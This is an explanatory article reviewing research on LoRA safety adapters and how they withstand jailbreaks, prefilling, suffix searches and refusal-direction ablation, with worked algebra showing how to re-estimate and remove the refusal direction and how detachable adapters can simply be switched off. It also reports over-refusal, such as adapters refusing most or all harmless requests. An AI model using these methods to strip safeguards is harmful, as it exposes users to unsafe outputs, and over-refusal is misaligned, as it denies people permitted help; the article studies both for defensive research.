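# How Safety Adapters for Language Models Hold Up Against Activation and Prompt Attacks

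## What is a safety adapter, and what can an attacker do to it?

A safety adapter is a small set of weights that developers add to a language model so that it refuses harmful requests. The base model is a released model that its maker has already trained to follow instructions. Training the adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The adapter is often thousands of times smaller than the base model, and developers can keep it in a separate file or merge it permanently into the model. They usually make adapters with low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

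When harmful questions are worded plainly, such an adapter can reduce harmful answers to almost none. But attackers can do more than ask plainly, and some of their methods involve working on the model's internals. How much protection remains then depends partly on what the adapter changed inside the model and partly on how much of the model the attacker can access.

### Refusal training

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each time giving every possible next token a probability. Refusal training shifts those probabilities. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a safe response, and adjusts the weights to make the safe response more probable. For a request x and a safe response with tokens y₁ to y_T, training maximizes

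log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained LoRA safety adapters for three instruction-tuned models this way, using 4,000 such pairs and no ordinary instruction data. They also tried direct preference optimization, which pairs each request with a good and a bad answer and trains the model to make the good one more likely relative to the bad one.

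The trained model may still answer harmful requests. The usual measure of that is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the model gives a harmful answer. Somebody, or some program, has to decide what counts as harmful. In the notation of Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a judge J takes the request P and the response R and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, so that over n requests

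ASR = (1/n) Σ J(Rᵢ; Pᵢ).

The judge may be a person, a second language model or a crude search for refusal phrases, and the choice affects the score a good deal. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) applied three automatic judges to the same answers from unprotected versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and got scores of 61%, 67% and 90%. The 90% came from a keyword check, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase, even harmless boilerplate.

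The opposite fault is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so a low ASR means little on its own. Mou and colleagues read the outputs of models after full fine-tuning, in which all of a model's weights were trained, on safety data alone, and found that the models often refused harmless instructions. This training also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, from 54.5 to 9.3, while training a LoRA adapter on the same data left the score at 53.5.

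### The arithmetic of LoRA

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. A matrix W with d rows and k columns turns an input vector x of length k into an output Wx of length d. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of W. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheaper way to fine-tune for any purpose, freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

h = Wx + (α/r) BAx.

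Here A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The developer picks a small value for r, called the rank, and the constant α sets the strength of the update. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them to the full output length. Before training, A holds random values and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model. Training changes only A and B.

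In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an attention matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, A and B have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 entries each, or 65,536 together, which is 1/256 (about 0.4%) as many as W. The adapter is even smaller relative to the whole model if the developer adapts only some of the matrices. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of attention matrix and shrank the file they had to store from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

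A low rank also limits what the update can do. BA can respond to at most r independent directions in the input, and everything it adds to the output lies in a space of at most r dimensions. Mou and colleagues compared the input directions that matter most to the safety update with those that matter most to the original matrix. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, the overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They give this as the reason LoRA does so little damage to other abilities. But an update this separate from the rest of the model might also be easy to remove. Finding out whether it is requires looking at what happens when the model runs, not just at its weights.

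The model keeps one vector for each token, and each layer in turn adds its output to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream. An adapter on a layer's matrices changes what the layer adds. Researchers have found that one direction in the residual stream, called the refusal direction, separates harmful from harmless prompts on average and largely controls whether the model refuses.

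### Detachable adapters, merged adapters and safety deltas

A detachable adapter stays in its own file. The software computes Wx and BAx separately and adds them, so one copy of the base model can serve many adapters. That suits a provider whose customers need different rules. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, point out that n safety policies have 2ⁿ possible subsets, so eight policies would require 256 separately trained models. They instead trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. It takes a numerical summary of each policy's text, masks the policies a customer doesn't need, combines the rest and produces A and B on demand.

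With every policy switched on, the share of responses that a judge model classed as safe rose from 80.0% to 97.6% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and from 70.8% to 90.1% for a smaller one. Writing the policies into the prompt instead raised the larger model's share to 93.6% and used about 2,080 tokens per query, compared with 577 for the adapter. The test prompts came from a fixed set, and no attacker tailored them to the adapter.

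To merge an adapter, the developer computes W + (α/r)BA once, sometimes scaling the adapter's term by a further coefficient, and stores the result in place of W. The adapter then no longer exists as a separate object. Developers merge adapters mainly for speed, since a merged model runs exactly as fast as the original.

A safety delta is a model's weights after safety training minus its weights before that training. It need not come from LoRA, so it can have full rank, and a developer can add it to another model whose matrices have the same shapes. Some repair methods instead compute the difference between an instruction-tuned model and the pre-trained model it came from, then trim an untrusted adapter to agree with that difference. When Arazzi and colleagues tested two such methods on LoRA adapters for specialist fields, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 54% to 47% with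 one and 44% with the other.

Public hubs offer huge numbers of LoRA adapters for medicine, law, finance and other fields, but the people who download them can't tell whether the training included any refusals. To address this, Arazzi and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on the same specialist data, one with safety examples mixed in and one without. They then trained a translator network to turn the unsafe adapter's weights into something close to the safe adapter's, a method they call neural weight translation. The user runs the translator once on a downloaded adapter and needs no training data. Across seven models, the average attack success rate fell from about 70% to 13%, and the adapters kept about 88% of their specialist behavior. These were raw pre-trained models with no refusal behavior of their own, so the result reflects the adapter alone and may not carry over to the instruction-tuned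 models that most people deploy.

The same work also reports weaker results. On 14 real adapters from a public hub, harmful and coherent answers fell from 49% to 35%, and two of the adapters got slightly worse. Automated attacks that reword the request raised the repaired models' attack success rate from 12% on plain harmful questions to between 28% and 33%, as scored by the same judge. When the researchers optimized an adapter against the translator, as a publisher could, the repaired model answered 85% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter without that tampering.

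They also found that the weight changes that made adapters safe in different fields pointed in almost unrelated directions (average cosine 0.03). Yet when they repaired an adapter, the activations for harmful prompts moved 36.7 units along the single refusal direction, compared with 6.1 for harmless questions. If many different weight changes all work through that one direction, an attacker might only need to remove it, without knowing anything about the weight changes.

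### Five attack families and the access they need

- In directional ablation, the attacker removes the component of the model's activations that lies along the refusal direction, or makes the same change permanently in the weights, which people call abliteration.
- In activation steering, the attacker adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to push it toward compliance.
- In prefilling, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from them.
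- In an optimized-suffix attack, an automated search finds text that raises the chance of compliance when the attacker appends it to a request.
- In many-shot prompting, the attacker fills a long prompt with example dialogues in which an assistant complies, so that the model imitates them.

Further fine-tuning, in which the attacker simply trains the refusals away, is a separate threat.

Which families of attack an attacker can use depends on their access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see only the generated text, attackers who also see the model's scores for each token, and attackers who have the full weights. Prefilling fits best in the second group, because it requires a feature that ordinary chat windows lack but does not require the weights.

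| Access | What the attacker can do | Attacks within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Send prompts and see the text that comes back | Many-shot prompting; suffixes found on another model or by trial and error |
| Interface with prefilling or token probabilities | Also start the answer, or see how likely each next token is, depending on which feature it offers | Also prefilling, or a suffix search guided by the probabilities |
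| Full weights | Inspect and change every weight and activation, and compute gradients | All five families; switching off a separate adapter |

A commercial service's place in this table can change. Anthropic once promoted prefilling as a way to control the format of an answer, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, launched in February 2026, does not support prefilling, and Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, can return an error for requests that use it. These changes don't affect people who run an open model on their own machine, because they write the whole input and can start the answer however they like.

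### Why not just switch the adapter off?

An attacker who has the weights and finds the adapter in a separate file doesn't need any of the five attack families. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, one command in a widely used model library disables every attached adapter, and the base model then runs without them. A companion guide, Hugging Face's *LoRA*, also covers unloading the adapter altogether. A detachable safety adapter therefore offers little protection against people who run the model themselves, though it does protect against those who only send it prompts.

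Merging only partly closes this shortcut. Hu and colleagues note that anyone who has A and B can recover W by subtracting BA from the merged matrix. Someone who has only the merged weights can often download the public base model and use it instead. A merged model is worth attacking when it contains something the base model lacks, such as specialist training in the same weights.

Directional ablation and steering are realistic threats mainly for merged adapters. For detachable adapters, they are still useful for testing how much the safety depends on a single direction. If removing that direction brings back most of the harmful answers, the adapter probably did little more than strengthen a mechanism the base model already had. The training must have put some of the safety outside that direction if refusals survive. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders can use only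 prompt attacks, plus prefilling if the company allows it.

### Static, transfer and adaptive tests

A static benchmark is a list of test prompts that stays the same for every model tested. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, is one example. The prompts may be plain requests or attacks that once worked on another model. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on one model and applies it unchanged to another. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or re-optimizes the attack against the defended model itself.

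Nasr and colleagues define "adaptive" more strictly than many papers do. The attacker must know how the defense works, tailor the attack to it, and devote considerable resources to it. Running a generic search algorithm on the defended model with little compute doesn't qualify. Two defenses against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model processes) let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Both defenses only rearrange or mark the text of the prompt and don't use an adapter, so the figures show how much results can differ between the two kinds of test, but not how a LoRA would perform.

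Even two tests of the same kind may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that ASRs can be compared only if they measure the same kind of quantity and each measures it validly. Two tests can easily fail the first condition by allowing different numbers of attempts per request. Suppose each independent attempt at an attack has a 5% chance of working. A tester who allows one attempt per request will report an ASR of about 5%, while one who allows 50 and counts a request as a success if any attempt works will report about 92% for the same model and attack.

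The cleanest comparison for a safety adapter is with its own base model, using the same requests, judge and number of attempts, and with the attack re-optimized for each model. Published work on adapters often skips the re-optimization. Mou and colleagues drew their training attacks from a fixed collection of 15 types, and they list attackers who adapt to the target model as an open problem.

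## How much safety does an adapter add on plain prompts and under attack?

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) made the most direct measurements in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, scoring models with and without LoRA safety adapters, both on plain harmful requests and under attack. Mou and colleagues, and Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *HARC*, tested LoRA adapters only on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Their results show more clearly how an adapter can weaken a model's other abilities and make it refuse harmless requests.

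### Refusal training against known jailbreaks

Mou and colleagues used three collections of jailbreaks. WildJailbreak has 2,210 synthetic prompts that draw on real conversations with chatbots. SG-Bench applies six stock techniques to a range of harmful questions, producing 8,652 prompts, and SALAD-Bench supplies another 5,000. The classifier Llama-Guard-2-8B labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The adapters did worst on WildJailbreak. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on that collection. Both full fine-tuning columns refer to supervised refusal training.

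| Model | Base model | LoRA, supervised refusals | LoRA, direct preference optimization (DPO) | Full fine-tuning, safety data only | Full fine-tuning, safety and ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05 | 7.80 | 29.40 | 0.05 | 16.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30 | 0.45 | 11.15 | 0.05 | 15.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70 | 7.15 | 40.00 | 0.00 | 29.35 |

On the other two collections, the supervised adapters cut the rates to nearly zero. On SG-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 36.63% to 0.85%, and Mistral's from 60.55% to 0.06%.

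The LoRA only slightly reduced Qwen's general abilities. Qwen's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 70.4 to 69.5 and its score on a set of math problems from 71.2 to 70.2, while its coding score rose slightly. Mistral lost a bit more, with MMLU falling from 56.8 to 53.4. Full fine-tuning on safety data alone produced even lower attack success rates (ASRs), but it severely damaged some of the models, including Llama, whose MMLU score collapsed. When Mou and colleagues added 12,000 ordinary instructions to the full fine-tuning, most of the knowledge scores recovered, but many of the harmful answers came back. The LoRA was safer than this mixed version on WildJailbreak and closer to the base model on most ability tests.

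The 4,000 training requests were themselves jailbreaks, of 15 types that people had collected online, so the experiment tests whether training on one set of known tricks carries over to other known tricks. A second experiment shows how much the coverage of the training data may matter. Mou and colleagues split the 15 types into three groups and trained on one group after another. The share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded against Qwen fell from 40.05% for the base model to 32.55%, 21.70% and 14.55% after the three rounds. Each round also added more training, so the new attack types may not explain the whole drop. But after the first round, the adapter still let through about four-fifths as many attacks as the base model did, and the final rate was nearly twice the 7.80% that Qwen reached when trained on all the types together. A developer who patches a model after each new jailbreak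 is in roughly this position, because each patch is trained on the previous round's attacks.

Mou and colleagues give no over-refusal rate for the LoRA models. The models' exam scores stayed steady, which shows that the adapters didn't make them refuse ordinary questions, but they may refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

### Robustness and refused harmless requests

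Chua and colleagues measured safety both on plain prompts and under attack. They trained LoRA adapters on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in several ways, then tested all of them with the same attacks and the same judge. One adapter was trained with supervised learning on refusals mixed with ordinary chat, and another with DPO on 3,000 preference pairs. The remaining methods train the model's activations, either alone or together with its output text. Circuit breakers push the activations for harmful content away from their values in the base model. The other two are RepBend (representation bending), a related method, and HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), which is new.

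HARC starts from the finding that a model represents "this request is harmful" and "I should refuse" along different directions in the residual stream. Researchers find the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal direction just after it, at the tokens that close the user's turn. Some jailbreaks weaken one signal and leave the other in place. HARC therefore trains the adapter so that both signals are strong whenever a request is harmful. Let p_harm be the cosine between the model's activation and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the same for refusal. On a harmful request the loss is

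max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref), with m = 0.5,

which reaches zero once both cosines are at least 0.5. On a harmless request the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both cosines down to zero or below. Similar terms apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the model recognizes the harm only once it has begun to write. Chua and colleagues add ordinary refusal training and a heavy penalty for drifting from the base model's token probabilities on harmless requests. As training changes the activations, they recompute the directions every 200 steps.

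The tests used four kinds of jailbreak. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request. PAP rephrases it as a persuasive appeal, DeepInception wraps it in layers of fiction, and CodeAttack disguises it as a programming task. For each attack, the tests used prompts for 100 harmful requests from its published set, so nobody tailored the wording to the adapters.

The attack success rates that Chua and colleagues report are rescaled average grades. A judge grades each answer from 1 (refuses) to 5 (complies fully), and the reported figure is (mean grade − 1)/4. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers complied fully and the rest were refusals, or that every answer got a 2, the grade for a warning or some general information. The scores can be compared within this study, but they shouldn't be compared with the percentages of Mou and colleagues. The refusal columns show the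 share of harmless requests refused on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

| Method | Llama: mean of four attacks | Llama: CodeAttack | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen: mean of four attacks | Qwen: CodeAttack | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.430 | 0.350 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 0.417 | 9.1% |
| Supervised refusals | 0.157 | 0.455 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 0.505 | 33.9% |
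| DPO | 0.067 | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 0.397 | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.277 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 0.392 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.295 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 0.025 | 100% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.290 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 0.340 | 2.6% |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 0.060 | 10.0% | 0.260 | 0.190 | 5.7% |

RepBend has by far the lowest attack score on Qwen, but the adapted model refused every harmless request in the test, and its score on a conversation benchmark fell from 0.824 to 0.100. These results may not represent RepBend fairly in general. Chua and colleagues had to re-implement it because the original training script didn't work with their software, and they trained it only once per model.

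The DPO adapter on Llama has a milder version of the same problem. It does better than HARC on the attacks, scoring 0.067 against HARC's 0.092, but it refuses nearly half of the harmless requests, while HARC refuses fewer of them than the base model does. Circuit breakers come close to HARC on Llama but help Qwen much less, even though Chua and colleagues trained the Qwen version for longer.

HARC combines ordinary refusal training with a drift penalty and a coupling of the two directions, so some of its advantage might come from the drift penalty and not from the coupling. Chua and colleagues checked this by adding the parts one at a time. On Llama, with refusal training alone, the mean attack score was 0.180 over three of the attacks (they left out DeepInception), and the model refused 23.9% of harmless requests. Adding the drift penalty cut over-refusal to 6.5% but made the model less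 robust, raising the attack score to 0.233. Adding the coupling terms as well improved both figures, to 3.5% and 0.120.

It is less clear whether supervised training or DPO makes the more robust adapter. Supervised training was clearly better on all three models that Mou and colleagues tested, but in the HARC comparison DPO was better on Llama and worse on Qwen. The two groups used different preference data and different amounts of training, and these differences seem to matter at least as much as the choice of method. Combining methods also has unpredictable effects. For the last row of the table, Chua and colleagues merged the HARC adapter into the weights and then trained a DPO adapter on top. This nearly eliminated successful attacks on Llama but nearly doubled the mean attack score on Qwen, from 0.133 to 0.260.

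### Requests disguised as code

Supervised refusal training cut Llama's PAIR score from 0.470 to 0.047 and its PAP score from 0.655 to 0.037, but it made both models worse on CodeAttack. HARC did only slightly better than the base models on CodeAttack, and that attack accounts for most of the harm that remains after HARC.

Chua and colleagues examined the activations to find out why. When the base model reads a CodeAttack prompt, its activations are nearly perpendicular to both directions, and along these directions they lie close to the activations for harmless prompts. The training can strengthen a faint harm signal but can do little if the signal is missing. A moderate harm signal does appear once the model starts writing the answer. The part of the loss that covers the answer was supposed to catch such cases, but after training, the activations for CodeAttack answers were still close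 to those for harmless answers.

Not all adapters have this limit. DPO lowered Llama's CodeAttack score to 0.157, though it also refused those harmless requests. Chua and colleagues suggest but haven't tested including CodeAttack's disguised requests when computing the directions. The gap between CodeAttack and the other three attacks also appears in larger models. On Llama-3.1-70B, HARC brought the other three below 0.01 but lowered CodeAttack only from 0.688 to 0.242. On Qwen2.5-72B, CodeAttack fell only from 0.632 to 0.438.

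An average over attacks can therefore look reassuring even when one kind of attack still works about as well as before, and an attacker can choose that one. Chua and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know about the two directions and target them. They did test further fine-tuning, and training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to return the HARC version of Llama to the base model's behavior.

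### Starting from a model without refusals

In both of these studies the base models already refused many harmful requests, so a low score after training reflects both the adapter and any safety training the model's maker had already done. Kumar and colleagues avoided most of this problem by starting from public abliterated versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, in which the refusal direction had been removed from the weights. Without an adapter, these models gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of the plain requests in AdvBench, so nearly all the refusals measured afterwards must come from the LoRA. The LoRA had rank 16 and changed only two of the attention matrices in each layer.

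They trained the adapters with DPO. For a request x with a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen reference copy assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model is kept close to the reference. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the safe answer and less to the unsafe one, relative to the reference.

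Standard DPO draws the pairs in random order and keeps one reference model throughout. Kumar and colleagues compared it with a curriculum that moves from easy pairs to hard ones. To rank the pairs, they had the untrained model answer each request and measured whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe answer or the unsafe one. They treated a pair as hard if the model's answer was closer to the unsafe one, then split the ranked pairs into three stages.

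Each stage introduces harder pairs gradually. After a fraction t/T of the steps, training draws only from the easiest share c of that stage's pairs, where c is roughly the square root of t/T. A quarter of the way through a stage, for example, training uses the easiest half. At the end of each stage, the current model becomes the new reference, so the next stage has to push the safe and unsafe answers further apart than they already are. The curriculum used no extra training steps, and on Yi it used fewer.

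The preference data needed a lot of cleaning. In one of the two public collections, 82% of the answers that annotators had marked as the safer of two were unsafe. In the other, 87% of the rejected answers were safe, often refusals that annotators had found unhelpful. After filtering, 10,931 of 92,840 pairs remained. Training an adapter on such data without checking it may teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

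### Plain requests, prefilling and suffixes

Kumar and colleagues tested the adapters on AdvBench and then under five attacks. For the prefilling attack, they supplied the beginning of a known harmful answer. For the transfer attack, they optimized suffixes against the original, non-abliterated release of each model. They ran the other three attacks, PAIR and two suffix searches, anew against each adapted model. One suffix search was BEAST, and the other makes random changes to the suffix and keeps those that raise the chance of compliance.

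The last column of the table shows the mean for these three re-optimized attacks, calculated from the five-attack averages, which Kumar and colleagues report only for the trained models. All figures give the percentage of answers that were harmful, and those for the adapters are averages over three training runs.

| Model and training | AdvBench, plain requests | Prefilling | Transferred suffixes | Re-optimized attacks |
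|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no adapter | 93.8 | 88.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, standard DPO | 15.6 | 41.6 | 23.6 | 34 |
| Llama-3-8B, curriculum | 7.8 | 29.1 | 10.4 | 25 |
| Qwen3-8B, no adapter | 94.4 | 88.8 | 68.8 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, standard DPO | 45.9 | 60.0 | 31.6 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B, curriculum | 9.7 | 23.5 | 13.4 | 40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, no adapter | 73.1 | 82.0 | 67.1 | – |
| Yi-1.5-9B, standard DPO | 2.1 | 34.2 | 16.4 | 34 |
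| Yi-1.5-9B, curriculum | 0.3 | 15.3 | 2.7 | 9 |

Yi with standard DPO is the clearest case of AdvBench results failing to predict safety under attack. It gives harmful answers to only 2.1% of AdvBench prompts, but that rate is 34.2% under prefilling, and the random suffix search alone succeeds on 38.3% of requests.

The standard adapter still adds robustness under attack, but much less than its score on plain requests suggests. Without an adapter, prefilling drew harmful answers from Yi 82.0% of the time. The standard adapter removed 97% of the harmful answers on plain AdvBench requests, 76% under transferred suffixes and 58% under prefilling. The curriculum version removed 81% under prefilling and held the random suffix search to a 5.8% success rate.

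Comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons along a row, because the attacks didn't use the AdvBench requests. The prefilling test uses 400 requests from a different dataset, the transferred suffixes use 398 from HarmBench, and the re-optimized attacks use only 40 from HarmBench. On all three models without an adapter, the transferred suffixes produced fewer harmful answers than the plain AdvBench requests did. This is probably because the HarmBench requests are harder to answer harmfully, or because the added text gets in the way once there are few refusals left to overcome. The 2.1% and the 34.2% for Yi therefore differ partly because the requests differ, and measuring how much this matters would require running both tests on the same requests.

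The way prefilled answers were scored may also inflate the rate. The judge, a version of GPT-4o-mini that agreed with human graders on 93% of a sample of plain-request answers, scored the attacker's opening together with the model's continuation. If the model refused after a harmful opening, the judge could still have marked the whole text as harmful. This affects every row in that column, so the comparison with the untrained model is still valid.

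The main weakness of the tests with re-optimized attacks is that they used only 40 requests, so 38.3% is about 15 successes and 5.8% is about two. The gap between the two Yi adapters is too large to be due to chance, but on Llama the difference under PAIR was within the variation between training runs. Kumar and colleagues ran the random suffix search once per request without restarts, and they call their figures a lower bound on what more searching would achieve. Generic searches on such a small budget are not adaptive attacks in the strict sense.

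Both kinds of adapter refused at most 1.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, so the curriculum's lower attack success rates don't come from refusing everything. Adapters trained with the curriculum scored 0.9 to 3.0 points lower on MMLU than those trained with standard DPO. Kumar and colleagues link the curriculum's advantage under prefilling to its making unsafe words less likely well into an answer as well as at the start.

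The results depend heavily on the training data. Kumar and colleagues repeated the training on about four times as many pairs from another collection, which they suspect is still noisy after filtering. Llama trained with standard DPO then gave harmful answers to 74.8% of AdvBench requests, up from 15.6% with the smaller, cleaner set. With the curriculum, the rate was still 65.8%. These were single runs, but the increase is far larger than the variation they saw between runs elsewhere.

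Developers would normally add an adapter to a model that still has its original refusals. Kumar and colleagues also trained adapters on the ordinary releases of the same three models. The harmful rate on AdvBench was 0.2% or less on every model with standard DPO, and zero with the curriculum. These rates are too low to show whether one adapter is better than another, and the paper reports no attack results for these versions. The curriculum had a large advantage under prefilling and suffix search on the abliterated models, but that advantage might shrink or vanish when the base model already has refusals.

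## What happens when the refusal direction is removed?

Kumar and colleagues started with models that had lost their refusal direction and trained adapters to restore the refusals. An attacker would instead remove the direction from a model that already has the adapter. This attack requires the weights and a few hundred prompts, but little computing power and no harmful answers to train on, so attackers are likely to try it before fine-tuning.

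### Finding the direction and removing it

To find the direction, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They record the residual stream at one layer, usually at the last token before the answer begins, average it over each set, and subtract:

m = (mean activation for harmful prompts) − (mean activation for harmless prompts).

Dividing m by its own length gives a vector r of length 1, the refusal direction. (In this section r is a direction, not the rank of a LoRA.) For any activation h, the number rᵀh measures how far h extends along r. Directional ablation subtracts exactly that much of r:

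h′ = h − r(rᵀh) = (I − rrᵀ)h.

Here I is the identity matrix. Multiplying h by the projection I − rrᵀ removes the part of h along r and keeps the part perpendicular to r.

Arditi and colleagues established the technique in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They extracted a refusal direction from each of 13 chat models, none of which had a separate safety adapter, and tested the models on 100 harmful requests that they normally refused nearly every time. Removing the direction at every layer and every token largely disabled the refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. Together, these results suggest that the direction helps cause refusal.

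An attacker can also make this change in the weights. Replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with (I − rrᵀ)W removes the component along r from its output. This has the same effect as ablating the activations while the model runs, except in some models. Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that the Gemma and OLMo models he tested rescale each layer's output after the matrix multiplication, which restores part of the direction.

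### What the projection leaves of an adapter

Suppose a developer has merged an adapter into one of these matrices, so that the layer writes (W + BA)x, with the LoRA's scaling factor folded into B. After the attack, it writes

(I − rrᵀ)(W + BA)x = (I − rrᵀ)Wx + (I − rrᵀ)BAx.

The adapter's contribution splits into two parts, BAx = r(rᵀBAx) + u, where u is perpendicular to r. The projection removes the part along r and leaves u unchanged. If every column of B is a multiple of r, the projection removes the adapter's entire contribution. If the columns of B span 16 dimensions, the projection removes at most one of them, but training may have concentrated nearly all of the adapter's effect in that dimension.

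A three-dimensional example shows the difference. The average activation is (4, 5, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference between these averages is m = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the unit vector along it is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). On some harmful prompt, the layer without an adapter writes (2, 1, 2). The table compares two adapters whose updates both have length 5. The "parallel" adapter's update is exactly along r, and the "sideways" adapter's update is mostly at right angles to r.

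| | No adapter | Parallel adapter | Sideways adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter's contribution | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | (0.84, 1.12, 4.8) |
| Layer's total output | (2, 1, 2) | (5, 5, 2) | (2.84, 2.12, 6.8) |
| Amount along r | 2 | 7 | 3.4 |
| Output after removing r | (0.8, −0.6, 2) | (0.8, −0.6, 2) | (0.8, −0.6, 6.8) |

Removing r erases the parallel adapter's effect, so the output is the same as if the adapter had never been trained. The sideways adapter loses only its component of 1.4 along r and keeps 4.8, or 96% of its length.

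It isn't obvious which kind real adapters resemble. Arazzi and colleagues measured a large shift along the refusal direction after repairing an adapter, which suggests the parallel kind, but this doesn't show how much the repair also shifted activations in other directions.

### Why a surviving update may not produce a refusal

Whether the model refuses depends on how later layers use the output. Suppose that in the example they trigger a refusal when the amount along r exceeds 3. Both adapters then work before the attack, when the amounts are 7 and 3.4, and fail after it, when both amounts are zero. The sideways adapter's 4.8 is still in the residual stream, but the later layers don't use it to trigger a refusal.

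Now suppose the later layers add half of the third coordinate to the amount along r before comparing the total with 3. After the attack, the total is 0.5 × 6.8 = 3.4 with the sideways adapter, so the model still refuses, but only 1 with the parallel adapter, so the model answers. To keep the model refusing after the attack, an adapter needs both a signal outside r and later layers that turn that signal into a refusal. Ordinary refusal training doesn't specifically reward this, since strengthening the existing signal also lowers the loss.

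An adapter could also survive the projection without making the model refuse harmful requests, if it strengthens only the recognition of harm. *HARC* trains one signal for harm and another for refusal, and Zhao and colleagues report that the two are separable, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety.

Removing r from earlier layers also changes the adapter's input x. If A responds mainly to the part of x along r, the adapter will add very little after the attack, regardless of the direction of B's output.

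### Which model should the direction come from?

Removing the base model's r from the adapted model is convenient, but it may miss what the adapter added. Suppose the sideways adapter adds its vector to every harmful prompt and nothing to harmless ones. The difference of means after that layer is then (3.84, 5.12, 4.8), which has length 8 and gives a new unit direction of (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). Its cosine with the old direction is 0.8. Removing the old direction leaves 4.8 of the 8 units that separate harmful from harmless prompts, while removing the new one leaves none on average. In the version of the example where the sideways adapter survived, removing the new direction lowers its score from 3.4 to −0.68, and the model answers.

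If the refusal directions of the base and adapted models have cosine similarity c, removing the base model's direction leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the length of the adapted model's direction. Even at a cosine of 0.95, almost a third remains. An adapter that withstands this attack may therefore do so only because the attacker removed the wrong direction. The tester should estimate the direction again on the adapted model and search again for the best layer.

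Evidence from other kinds of training suggests that such shifts are common. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fully fine-tuned three pre-trained models with different methods and found that each method moved the refusal direction away from the original model's. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also change the layer and token position where researchers find the direction.

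Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training so that it learns to refuse despite the disturbance. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that this made Llama-2-7B-chat more robust overall to the removal of refusal directions taken from various models. But when the direction came from the defended model itself, that model was more vulnerable than versions trained with ordinary safety fine-tuning or with adversarial training on the input embeddings. Two dimensions accounted for about 75% of the variation in the differences between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so its own direction captured refusal unusually precisely.

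### One refusal direction or several?

The algebra above assumes that the attacker removes a single direction, and later work disputes that refusal has only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues used optimization to look for regions of directions that control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Each cone contains every non-negative combination of its basis vectors, and every direction inside it can control refusal.

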